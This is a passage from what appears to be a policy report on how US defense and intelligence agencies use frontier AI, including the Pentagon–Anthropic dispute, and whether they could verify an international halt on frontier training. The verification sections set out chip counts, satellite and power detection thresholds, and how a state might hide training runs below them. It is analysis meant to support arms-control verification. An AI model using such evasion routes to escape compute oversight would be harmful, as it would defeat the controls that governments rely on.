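On 5 June Trump extended the approach to the intelligence agencies. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he ordered them and the Pentagon to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". They had 120 days to change their procurement so that staff would no longer have weaker models than the public. He also told them to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company could switch off, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies that secured this protection would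 be better placed under a halt, because they would be relying on the same models for years.

### Contracts and deployments

The public record of what the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies spend on frontier AI is patchy. An August 2026 New York Times report, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, gave spending by the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA only as "billions". The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Biddle (2026) described those dealings as an intimate relationship in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Anthropic signed one contract whose value is known, for $200 million, in July 2025.

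In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reported that more than 1.3 million people had by then used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform for commercial models. That number probably includes many people who tried it only once, so it is better evidence of access than of reliance. An unnamed Pentagon official told The New York Times that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, well within Hegseth's 30-day limit.

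The Pentagon has been less eager to pay for testing. Its latest budget request would cut by two thirds the office that tests weapons under realistic conditions, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies, is the best-known AI system used in combat. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes it as a platform that combines data from sensors to detect objects in real time. In the war with Iran, it has helped analyze intelligence and suggested targets for airstrikes. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) cites a report that an operator needed only four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it.

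Such speed can make an outdated record deadly. A missile strike on a school near an Iranian military base killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that Maven had picked the school because of outdated information, since the site had stopped being part of a military compound by 2016. He blamed the people who had not updated the database and those who had built such a fast system. A more capable model using the same records might not have prevented the strike.

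The Army has also sent nearly 10,000 AI-powered drones to the Middle East since the war with Iran began, officials told ABC News. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who helped write the department's current AI policy, said such a drone can steer by comparing images of the ground below it. He thought it was probably less reliable than a Tomahawk cruise missile, but a Tomahawk costs millions of dollars and the drone costs a small fraction of that.

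On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would build and supply drones and robots for all the services (Reuters, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, and the Pentagon wants to launch it by October 2027, but Congress has to approve it first (Weeks, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). Congress may well agree, because the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a similar command in June. Much of the command's equipment would probably run on small, specialized models that fit inside a drone, and a halt on frontier training would not affect those models.

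According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, the "super intelligence" in Weeks's title is the federal government's new name for AI in general. Some experts consider the name more aspirational than accurate. It could also cause trouble for a treaty banning "superintelligence". When Admiral Mullen signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligent AI, the word meant machines far more capable than people. An officer who reads about such a treaty now might reasonably think it would stop him from using his drones.

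### Which uses need newer models

The uses that officials have described can be sorted roughly by the kind of AI they need:

| Use | What it needs | Likely effect of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects in images, steering drones | Narrow systems, some of them years old | Very little |
| Drafting reports, sorting intercepts, paperwork | General-purpose models already in service | Work continues, with slower improvement |
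| Suggesting targets and the weapons to hit them | Existing models connected to military data | Work continues, with slower improvement |
| Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | The newest models | Current ability stays, expected gains do not come |
| Running long operations through AI agents | Existing models for some tasks, future ones for others | Some plans stall |

Allen described how the first kind of system differs from the next two. In about 2019, a model could detect 20 people in a drone photograph. A current model can also determine that none of them were there yesterday, that they have weapons nearby, and that they are standing next to a vehicle with a certain range. It can nearly write the first draft of the intelligence report, and it can recommend which planes or artillery should attack. The armed forces could keep doing all of this even if nobody ever trained a better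 model.

Even older systems have saved a lot of labor. SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution* describes a Georgetown University case study which found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best American unit of recent times, with 2,000 fewer people. The study came out about two years before the models now in service. In the Iran war, Air Force special operations troops used AI to produce a less classified version of top secret intelligence within seconds, so they could share it with drone operators.

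The agencies have also barely begun some of the work that existing models can do. In September 2026 David Imbordino, head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said his agency was still looking at how AI could sort the huge volume of signals it collects. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that he expected analysts would soon evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than with current methods, which can take days or weeks.

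One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that with a paid Claude subscription at home they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil would not let the official build agents or connect a model to an inbox. This is one person's estimate about office work, but better software connections could reduce the twelvefold difference without any new model. If that difference is even roughly typical, the Pentagon could keep getting more out of its AI for years after a halt.

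Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because that model might not have "kept up with the frontier" and American troops would have been worse off. Most of that disadvantage would come from fighting an enemy with better AI. A halt would remove it if everyone complied, but would make it worse if China evaded the halt.

Cyber operations depend most on the newest models. An attacker can exploit an unknown software flaw only until someone finds and repairs it. Better models tend to find flaws that earlier ones missed, so an agency with last year's model may leave flaws in its own networks that a rival's newer model can find. Even so, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, chief AI officer of Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations, said in April 2026 that his operators were "very well set for what they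 need right now". According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), his command was building systems that could switch between models, including Chinese ones if operators wanted them.

Novotny was speaking just as much stronger models arrived, and the NSA has since sought as many of them as it can get. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). A June executive order has the NSA's director decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to need extra scrutiny. Developers can voluntarily give the government such models up to 30 days before their other trusted partners get them, so the NSA stands to gain a head start on them.

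A halt would probably help the NSA's defenders more than its hackers. If every country stopped AI development at the same level, defenders would gradually repair most of the flaws that models at that level can find, though old equipment that nobody updates would stay vulnerable. American networks would become harder to break into, and so would Chinese and Russian ones.

### The dispute with Anthropic

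The Pentagon's attempt in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's Claude models is the best public evidence of how much the agencies depend on frontier AI. Claude was already deeply embedded in classified military systems. Small Wars Journal reports that American forces used it in January in the operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and again on the first day of the war with Iran.

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Raytheon does not dictate how the armed forces use its missiles. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon's proposed compromise contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", as PBS's *Trump orders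 federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to foreign adversaries, and barred defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 40 organizations. A former official told The New York Times that "panic set in" because the Pentagon had just barred itself from what could be the most powerful new cyberweapon in history. The NSA was one of the organizations that received Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though it is part of the Defense Department.

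The White House made an exception. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved the arrangement. One reason was that the intelligence agencies did not have enough of NVIDIA's latest chips to run the newest models from OpenAI and others, while Mythos could run on older chips. The NSA's dependence on Mythos in particular therefore came partly from a shortage of chips, which money and time could fix.

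The NSA used Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Senior NSA officials argued that without it, it would be much harder to find and repair vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's systems. A senior official who had recently left the government said that ending its use would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, cites a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

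Some claims about Mythos went too far. In June Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ...". A US official later told a journalist that Warner had misunderstood, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The official said the director was describing a controlled exercise in which the agency's own testers attacked internal networks. Finding security holes during a test is still impressive, but it does not show how the model would perform against an alert enemy.

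Parts of the NSA briefly had to do without the newer Mythos 5 after the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models in June. Some of the agency's analysts learned that they would lose access, though the agency may still have had older versions. The government lifted the restrictions about two weeks later, so we can't tell from this episode how well the NSA could have managed with older models for a year or more, as it would have to under a halt.

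The Pentagon found Claude easier to replace than Mythos. Emil Michael said on 10 September that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models and would finish by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier. Michael said its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had a strong incentive to make the switch sound successful, and Pentagon officials had already put the figure close to 100 percent in August. But even if he exaggerated, the department replaced most of a deeply embedded product in a little over six months.

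In July the Air Force told many contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control systems by 1 September. A month later it told them to stand by and warned that the guidance could change again depending on the litigation.

That litigation was still unresolved in late November. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the company challenged both designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude as a national security risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation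 of Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, and on 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI sold models that could do most of the same work. It still needed frontier models from some company, and nobody in the dispute suggested that it should stop using them. The NSA kept Mythos because the model at first had no close substitute. Other developers have since released models with similar abilities, so the agency may need Mythos less than it did in the spring.

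If a president proposes a halt, the phrase "unilateral disarmament" is likely to come up again, but it would describe a halt poorly. The former official was talking about the United States giving up a model it already had while its rivals gave up nothing. A halt would let the NSA keep that model and would bind the rivals too. The remark is still evidence of how quickly the agency came to value the model. In March 2026 the NSA was working without Mythos, and by August its senior officials were arguing that they could hardly spare it.

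### Ratcliffe's speech and the threat assessment

CIA Director John Ratcliffe told officials and technology companies on 30 June that it "would not be misplaced" to describe the capabilities of frontier models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). He said the comparison had come up in conversations with the president's national security and economic advisers.

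Ratcliffe's answer was to adopt AI faster. "We can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach", he said, because none exists, and he promised that the CIA would take "smart risks" and correct course along the way. He did not discuss limits on developing AI, either domestically or through international agreement.

When he became director, he made emerging technology a top priority for the CIA, alongside China. He said that before he took over, the agency could need 24 months to buy a new technology for agency-wide use and at least nine more to check its security, by which time it was out of date. He wanted to complete most purchases within six months, and said the agency had made nearly 400 in the past half year.

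Ratcliffe was speaking to companies that sell technology to the CIA, so he was unlikely to dwell on reasons to buy less of it. His remarks are a poor guide to what its analysts would write about a particular treaty. But as director he would help present the agencies' judgement to the Senate, and senators would ask why the United States should stop improving something he had compared to a nuclear weapon. He could answer that the comparison is a reason for a treaty, though he has given no sign of thinking so.

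In its annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, the intelligence community called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the "most capable competitor" to the United States, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The agencies found that AI had influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, which they considered a significant change in the nature of warfare. They stressed the importance of American dominance in AI and warned that other powers' progress was challenging it.

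They also warned that autonomous weapons need careful human engineering before armed forces deploy them widely. The assessment does not compare possible American policies. An analyst who accepts every finding could therefore favor a halt to stop China from catching up, or oppose one because China might cheat.

The second answer seems to be more common inside the government. More than 1,300 AI workers have called for the country to slow development, and The New York Times reported that people inside the administration, among others, reply by asking "What about China?" They believe the United States has a lead of about six months and fear losing it.

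### Caution in uniform and in the Senate

Some senior officers are warier than Hegseth. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. He could imagine AI deciding which targets to hit, but only if people were confident that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Hegseth, his superior, was pressing for speed at the time.

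His colleagues at the conference talked mostly about more mundane uses. The command's top enlisted official wanted AI to do administrative tasks, and its head of acquisition said it should enhance an operator's judgement without replacing it. Helen Toner, who directs the Georgetown center that published the artillery study, said the public often underestimates how cautiously the American military approaches new technology. Commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes not hitting their own troops or civilians.

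Bradley's condition is about when a commander should trust an AI system with a weapon. He did not suggest that companies should stop training more capable models, and nothing he said shows how he would judge a treaty that stopped them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee took much the same position in June, when it approved its version of the annual defense bill by 18 votes to 9. Most of the bill's rules on autonomous weapons came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". An autonomous weapon would have to let people supervise it, interrupt it and take manual control, and it would have to record how it chose its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

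The same bill would forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also wanted to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the committee did not include that. The Pentagon wants a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would have to test whether autonomous weapons work as expected.

None of these rules would limit the training of frontier models. Elsewhere in the bill, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and supported its plans for generative AI and agents. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, which was already rewriting its directive on autonomous weapons on Trump's orders. Congress has separately assigned the longer-term questions to the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee.

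Another provision, backed by Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, would have the Pentagon assess whether troops who use AI are losing essential skills. If they are, an order to switch AI off would become harder to carry out each year, though a halt would not require such an order.

People who support rules on use could therefore end up either supporting a halt or opposing it. An officer who shares Bradley's worry might welcome a few years without new models, so that testing could catch up with the ones already in service. He might also object to a halt because the next model could make fewer mistakes with a weapon than the current one.

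## Whether intelligence agencies could monitor a halt on frontier AI

If a president asked the Senate to approve a halt on frontier AI, senators would want an intelligence estimate like those on the chemical weapons treaty and New START. The agencies would have to say where the chips that train frontier models are, what they are used for, whether any country has an undeclared data center, and how soon a country would benefit from cheating.

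Public research suggests that intelligence agencies could detect a violation that needed hundreds of thousands of chips, but would probably miss one that needed a few hundred. How small a violation they would need to detect depends on the limit the halt sets, and published proposals for that limit differ by a factor of a thousand. The agencies may have methods that outside researchers do not know about.

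### The limits in the draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. They measure training in floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs, and propose four limits:

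- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further, which researchers call post-training.
- Any training run above 10^22 operations needs approval in advance from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Nobody may keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

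The first limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as that limit allows. Scher and his colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model.

Other proposals are much looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Two would prohibit training only above 10^27 operations, and one would set the limit at 10^25.

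### How many chips a violation would need

The number of chips a training run needs is

$$N = \frac{C}{r \times u \times t}$$

where C is the number of operations, r is how many operations a chip can do per second, u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second. Assume that it achieves 40 percent of this, that the run lasts 100 days, and that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

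| Size of run | H100s needed | Power | Could satellites find the site if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | Yes |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | Yes |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | Probably not |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | No |

At 2025 prices, the chips for the largest run would cost about $9 billion and those for the smallest about $9 million. The last column uses Koopmanschap and Barten's finding that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s.

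Different assumptions would change the number of chips, but by much less than the choice of limit does. Scher and his colleagues assume that the chips use less precise arithmetic, which doubles their speed, and achieve 50 percent of that speed. With those assumptions, the smallest run would need about 117 chips instead of 290. A violator could also train for a year on a quarter as many chips. Newer chips need less power for the same work.

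Better algorithms matter more in the long run. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued during a halt, a model that takes 290,000 chips to train today would take about 10,700 in three years, close to the smallest site satellites can reliably find. It would take about 3,600 in four years and about 290 in a little over six. Progress could be even faster now that AI systems do part of the research.

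The draft treaty would therefore ban research that makes training more efficient. Otherwise governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and the agencies would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

### Where the chips are

Chips are easiest to count at the factories that make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the specialized memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a registered data center. No treaty provides for this yet, but there are few enough factories to make it practical. China's chip industry, which already makes some notable AI chips, would need the same inspections.

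Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. If each were as powerful as an H100, they would be enough for three of the largest runs in the table at once. Some of the untraced chips may be in China. Scher and his colleagues say smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s there.

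American agencies had a similar problem with spare SS-20 missiles in 1988, but chip sales at least leave records that an agency can compare with a country's declaration.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI also looks for the buildings that house the chips, using satellite images, building permits and other local documents, and publishes a map of them with their owners and power capacity. It has located sites containing about 15 percent of the world's frontier chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a broader search could find more. But an intelligence agency searching in China could not count on finding the equivalent of American building permits.

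Analysts can recognize a data center in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs a row of tall cooling towers, which buildings that small rarely have. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed every smaller one. The sample was small, and they acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips depends on this one analysis.

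Electricity records are also better for finding large data centers than small ones. A data center draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Investigators looking for a 10-megawatt data center would have to rule out other steady users, such as cryptocurrency mines, but there would be few enough to check. A 0.1-megawatt site would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Unlike satellite images, detailed electricity records also require the local power company's cooperation.

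All of this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that concealing 100,000 chips would be difficult, but that the agencies could not fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more pessimistic and treat satellite images only as a supplement to other methods. They wanted methods that would still work against a state determined to cheat, and such a state can put a data center underground or disguise it as another kind of plant.

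Some researchers have also worried about data centers on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider these less likely than hidden sites on land, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. A hidden site on land would also need repairs, and therefore a crew of technicians who knew about it.

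### What the chips are doing

Under a halt, companies and governments could keep running existing models (inference). The same chips can also train new models, so an agency that had found every data center would still have to find out how each was being used. Satellites cannot show this, just as they could not see inside missile silos under SALT II.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable today but too labor-intensive for continuous monitoring. Inspectors could count the chips, check their serial numbers and see whether the power was on. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would hinder training more than inference because, with the algorithms of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data.

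The draft treaty's rules for inspecting suspicious sites have a serious weakness. A country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of a formal request, up to 20 times a year. But each request would need the agreement of every member of an executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites. A veto would look suspicious, but intelligence agencies still wouldn't know what was in the building. The INF Treaty was stronger in this respect because it gave American inspectors a right to visit former missile bases at short notice.

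The draft also allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, since armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any foreigners in their data centers. American agencies would probably welcome lighter checks on their own computers, but they would be less happy about China getting the same treatment, because a military site is an obvious place to run a secret project.

Technical monitoring could eventually show more than an inspector can see. Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, three technical and three from people or intelligence work. They argue that each could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

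The first layer is inside the chip. Security features could make the chip run only approved basic software and keep a signed record of its work, which inspectors could check without copying the model. NVIDIA and other companies already sell chips with limited versions of these features, but researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections, sometimes on small budgets. A government that owned the chips would have far more resources than these researchers and could take the chips apart. Scher and his colleagues estimate that developing secure versions would take two to five years, and companies might then have to replace millions of older chips.

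The other two technical layers use separate devices, which engineers could fit to existing chips. One is a tap that records a sample of the data passing between chips. The other is a set of sensors that measure power use and temperature. The operator would declare what work the chips had done, and inspectors would check the declaration in two steps:

1. They would repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on computers they trusted and see whether the results matched.
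2. They would use the sensor readings to estimate how much work the chips had done in total, and check that the declared work accounted for nearly all of it.

If the sensors showed 100 days of full use and the operator declared 60, inspectors would ask about the other 40. The method has a margin of error, so a small amount of secret training could go unnoticed in a very large data center. For example, a training run of 10^24 operations uses only a thousandth of the computing that a 290,000-chip center can do in 100 days.

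Nobody has yet built such a system and tested it against a government trying to defeat it. Taps also reveal little if the operator encrypts the data and withholds the key. Soviet encryption of missile telemetry raised a similar concern among American analysts in the 1970s. The operator would worry that the devices might steal its models, so both sides would have to inspect every design. A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would avoid some of this difficulty by monitoring the link between a data center and the outside world instead of every chip. Inspectors would still have to interpret the raw evidence this method provides, and it would not help them find undeclared sites.

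Until such methods work, governments can take the cruder step of switching off any chips whose use they cannot verify and having inspectors make sure they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable for known sites, and they are probably right. But switching off chips would take computing power away from the existing models that a halt is supposed to leave in use, including those the armed forces now rely on.

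### People who know

The last three layers in Baker and colleagues' list are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work, including spies and intercepts. Governments already have these methods, and they are the only ones on the list that are about as useful for small sites as for large ones.

Training a frontier model has usually involved many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, not counting many of the people who built and maintained the data centers. If each of 300 people had a 1 percent chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 95 percent, compared with 26 percent for 30 people. A government would choose its staff for loyalty and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower.

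The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families. That might encourage a Chinese engineer who feared superintelligence to come forward, but American agencies would have no good way to estimate how many such engineers there are. Whistleblowers could also become a weaker source of evidence over time, because a secret project that used AI for most of its research would need fewer people who could report it.

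Human sources matter most for the ban on research, since a better algorithm may leave no physical trace. Scher and his colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track many of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify such a ban, some of them meant to uncover secret projects. It ranks them by informally judging their costs and benefits, so the list is closer to a plan for further work than to evidence that the agencies could enforce the ban.

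### How quickly a violator could gain an advantage

A treaty passes the timing test if detection and response together take less time than breakout. For AI, breakout time is the hardest of the three to estimate, because nobody knows how much training would give a country a significant advantage. This example assumes that one run of 10^27 operations would be enough and would take about three months. It also assumes that the United States would respond by training a similar model in the data centers it still had, and would need a month to decide and three months to train. The response would then take four months, about a month longer than breakout, so the treaty would fail the test even if the agencies detected the violation as soon as the run began.

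| How a country breaks out | Breakout time | Time the agencies have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Openly uses a declared data center | 3 months | None; the test fails by a month |
| Uses a hidden site that it had before the halt | 3 months | None; the test fails by a month |
| Builds a new site in 4 months, then trains | 7 months | 3 months |
| Builds a new site in 12 months, then trains | 15 months | 11 months |
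| Has to rebuild its supply of AI chips first | 10 years or more | At least 9 years |

The construction times come from Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Four months is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data center, and 12 months is the shortest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt site. The ten-year figure is a rough estimate by Scher and his colleagues for a world that had dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them.

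An open violation is less dangerous than the first row suggests. If a country expelled inspectors, the other side would know within days, and both sides would then need about three months to train a new model. The violator would lead by roughly the month Washington spent deciding. For comparison, Finke puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. A one-month lead might be tolerable, unless the new model could speed up the development of the next one.

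A hidden site that already existed would be worse, because its owner could finish training before anyone in Washington knew there was a decision to make. The agencies would have to find such sites before the halt began, so the draft treaty calls for gathering intelligence in advance. According to a 2025 assessment by its drafters, large secret government sites probably did not exist yet, but that could change as governments came to see how much AI mattered, which is a reason to start looking well before any negotiation.

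New sites are the easiest to monitor. A 400-megawatt data center is about 40 times the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect, and its owner would have to divert 290,000 chips from registered buyers. Agencies could plausibly notice an unconcealed site within three months, though the time would be tight. Building underground would hide more but would probably take longer, which would give the agencies more time.

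These times would shrink if algorithms kept improving. After three years of improvement at the past rate, a data center that now needs 100 days to train a given model would need about four. No government could detect the training run and organize a response in time. To keep breakout slow, a treaty would have to successfully restrict research or reduce the number of chips. Scher and his colleagues considered destroying existing chips but decided against it, because people could then no longer use models that are already safe.

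A country could also leave the treaty legally. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal because a country outside the treaty, even with enough chips, would need at least that long to build a data center. Members who gave notice as soon as construction started could resume training in time to stay ahead. The 1963 test ban required about three months' notice. A longer notice period would give intelligence agencies more warning that a member was leaving, but it could keep members bound while an outsider caught up.

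### Whether software can be counted

Many arms control experts doubt that a treaty can limit software. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that nuclear treaties worked because inspectors could take physical measurements that experts on both sides accepted. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the banned SS-20 from a permitted missile that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. They add that AI differs from nuclear weapons because private companies develop it, it is digital and can advance in small laboratories, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

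Supporters of a halt answer that the agencies would monitor it by counting chips. Training a frontier model today takes thousands of specialized processors, which come from a few factories and use a great deal of power. In some ways they are easier to monitor than missiles, which use no electricity in storage.

This reply works for a halt on large-scale training but not for agreements limiting how armed forces use AI, which are Fujimoto and Benz's main concern. An inspector who knows where every chip is still can't tell whether a drone's software will pick the right target. Inspectors would not need to know that to monitor a halt, because it would limit only the training of new models.

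Even for a halt, the number of chips shows only what a country could do with them. New START dealt with a similar problem through warhead inspections. The equivalent for AI would be taps, sensors and repeated calculations, which engineers have not finished developing. The sceptics are also right that small laboratories can make progress, and counting chips becomes less useful each time one finds a way to train with fewer.

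### Large and small violations

On the scale that the Senate Intelligence Committee used for SALT II, the public evidence would support high confidence that the agencies could find a site of 100,000 or more chips if nobody had tried to hide it. Moderate confidence seems right if a government had hidden it carefully. To find a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, the agencies would depend heavily on sales records and human sources, and their confidence would be lower.

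For declared data centers, intelligence agencies could be highly confident that chips were switched off, but much less confident today about what running chips were doing. That should improve if the monitoring devices work.

Intelligence agencies would have low confidence in detecting a secret run of 10^24 operations on about 290 chips. The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, but the search for the smallest of these is expected to take two years, according to its appendix. The draft rates satellites as no help in finding clusters that small, and whistleblowers and sales records as very useful. These ratings are untested judgements by people who want the treaty.

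Missing a training run of 10^24 operations may not matter at first. With the algorithms of 2025, the resulting model would be weaker than DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can already download. By Paul Nitze's standard of effective verification, the United States could tolerate that, as it could tolerate a few hidden SS-20s. A halt set at 10^27 would be easier to monitor, because breaking it would take far more chips. But it would also let countries legally train much stronger models, and a country just under the limit would be closer to an advantage if it decided to cheat.

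Post-training is the more worrying small violation, because it starts from a model that is already powerful. On the assumptions in the table, 29 chips could reach the draft's limit of 10^23 operations in 100 days. On the draft's own assumptions, 16 H100s could pass it in about 73 days, and the draft lets anyone keep that many without monitoring. How much a violator would gain is uncertain. Satellites and power records could not help the agencies detect the violation, so they would probably find out only if someone involved told them or the improved model turned up in use.

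## How the agencies might judge a halt, and what might win their support

No president has asked the chiefs or the intelligence agencies to assess a halt on frontier AI, so nobody knows what they would say. A few former officials and outside analysts have taken positions. Congress has ordered a Pentagon committee to study the most advanced AI, and in November 2026 Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping reached an understanding about its military use. But none of this is an official assessment of a halt, so forecasts rely on inference, mostly from how the chiefs judged earlier treaties.

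### The case against AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a full case against any treaty that would limit cutting-edge AI. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They were responding mainly to China's July 2025 proposal for a world AI organization, which falls far short of a halt, but their case also applies to a halt treaty. Their argument has three main premises.

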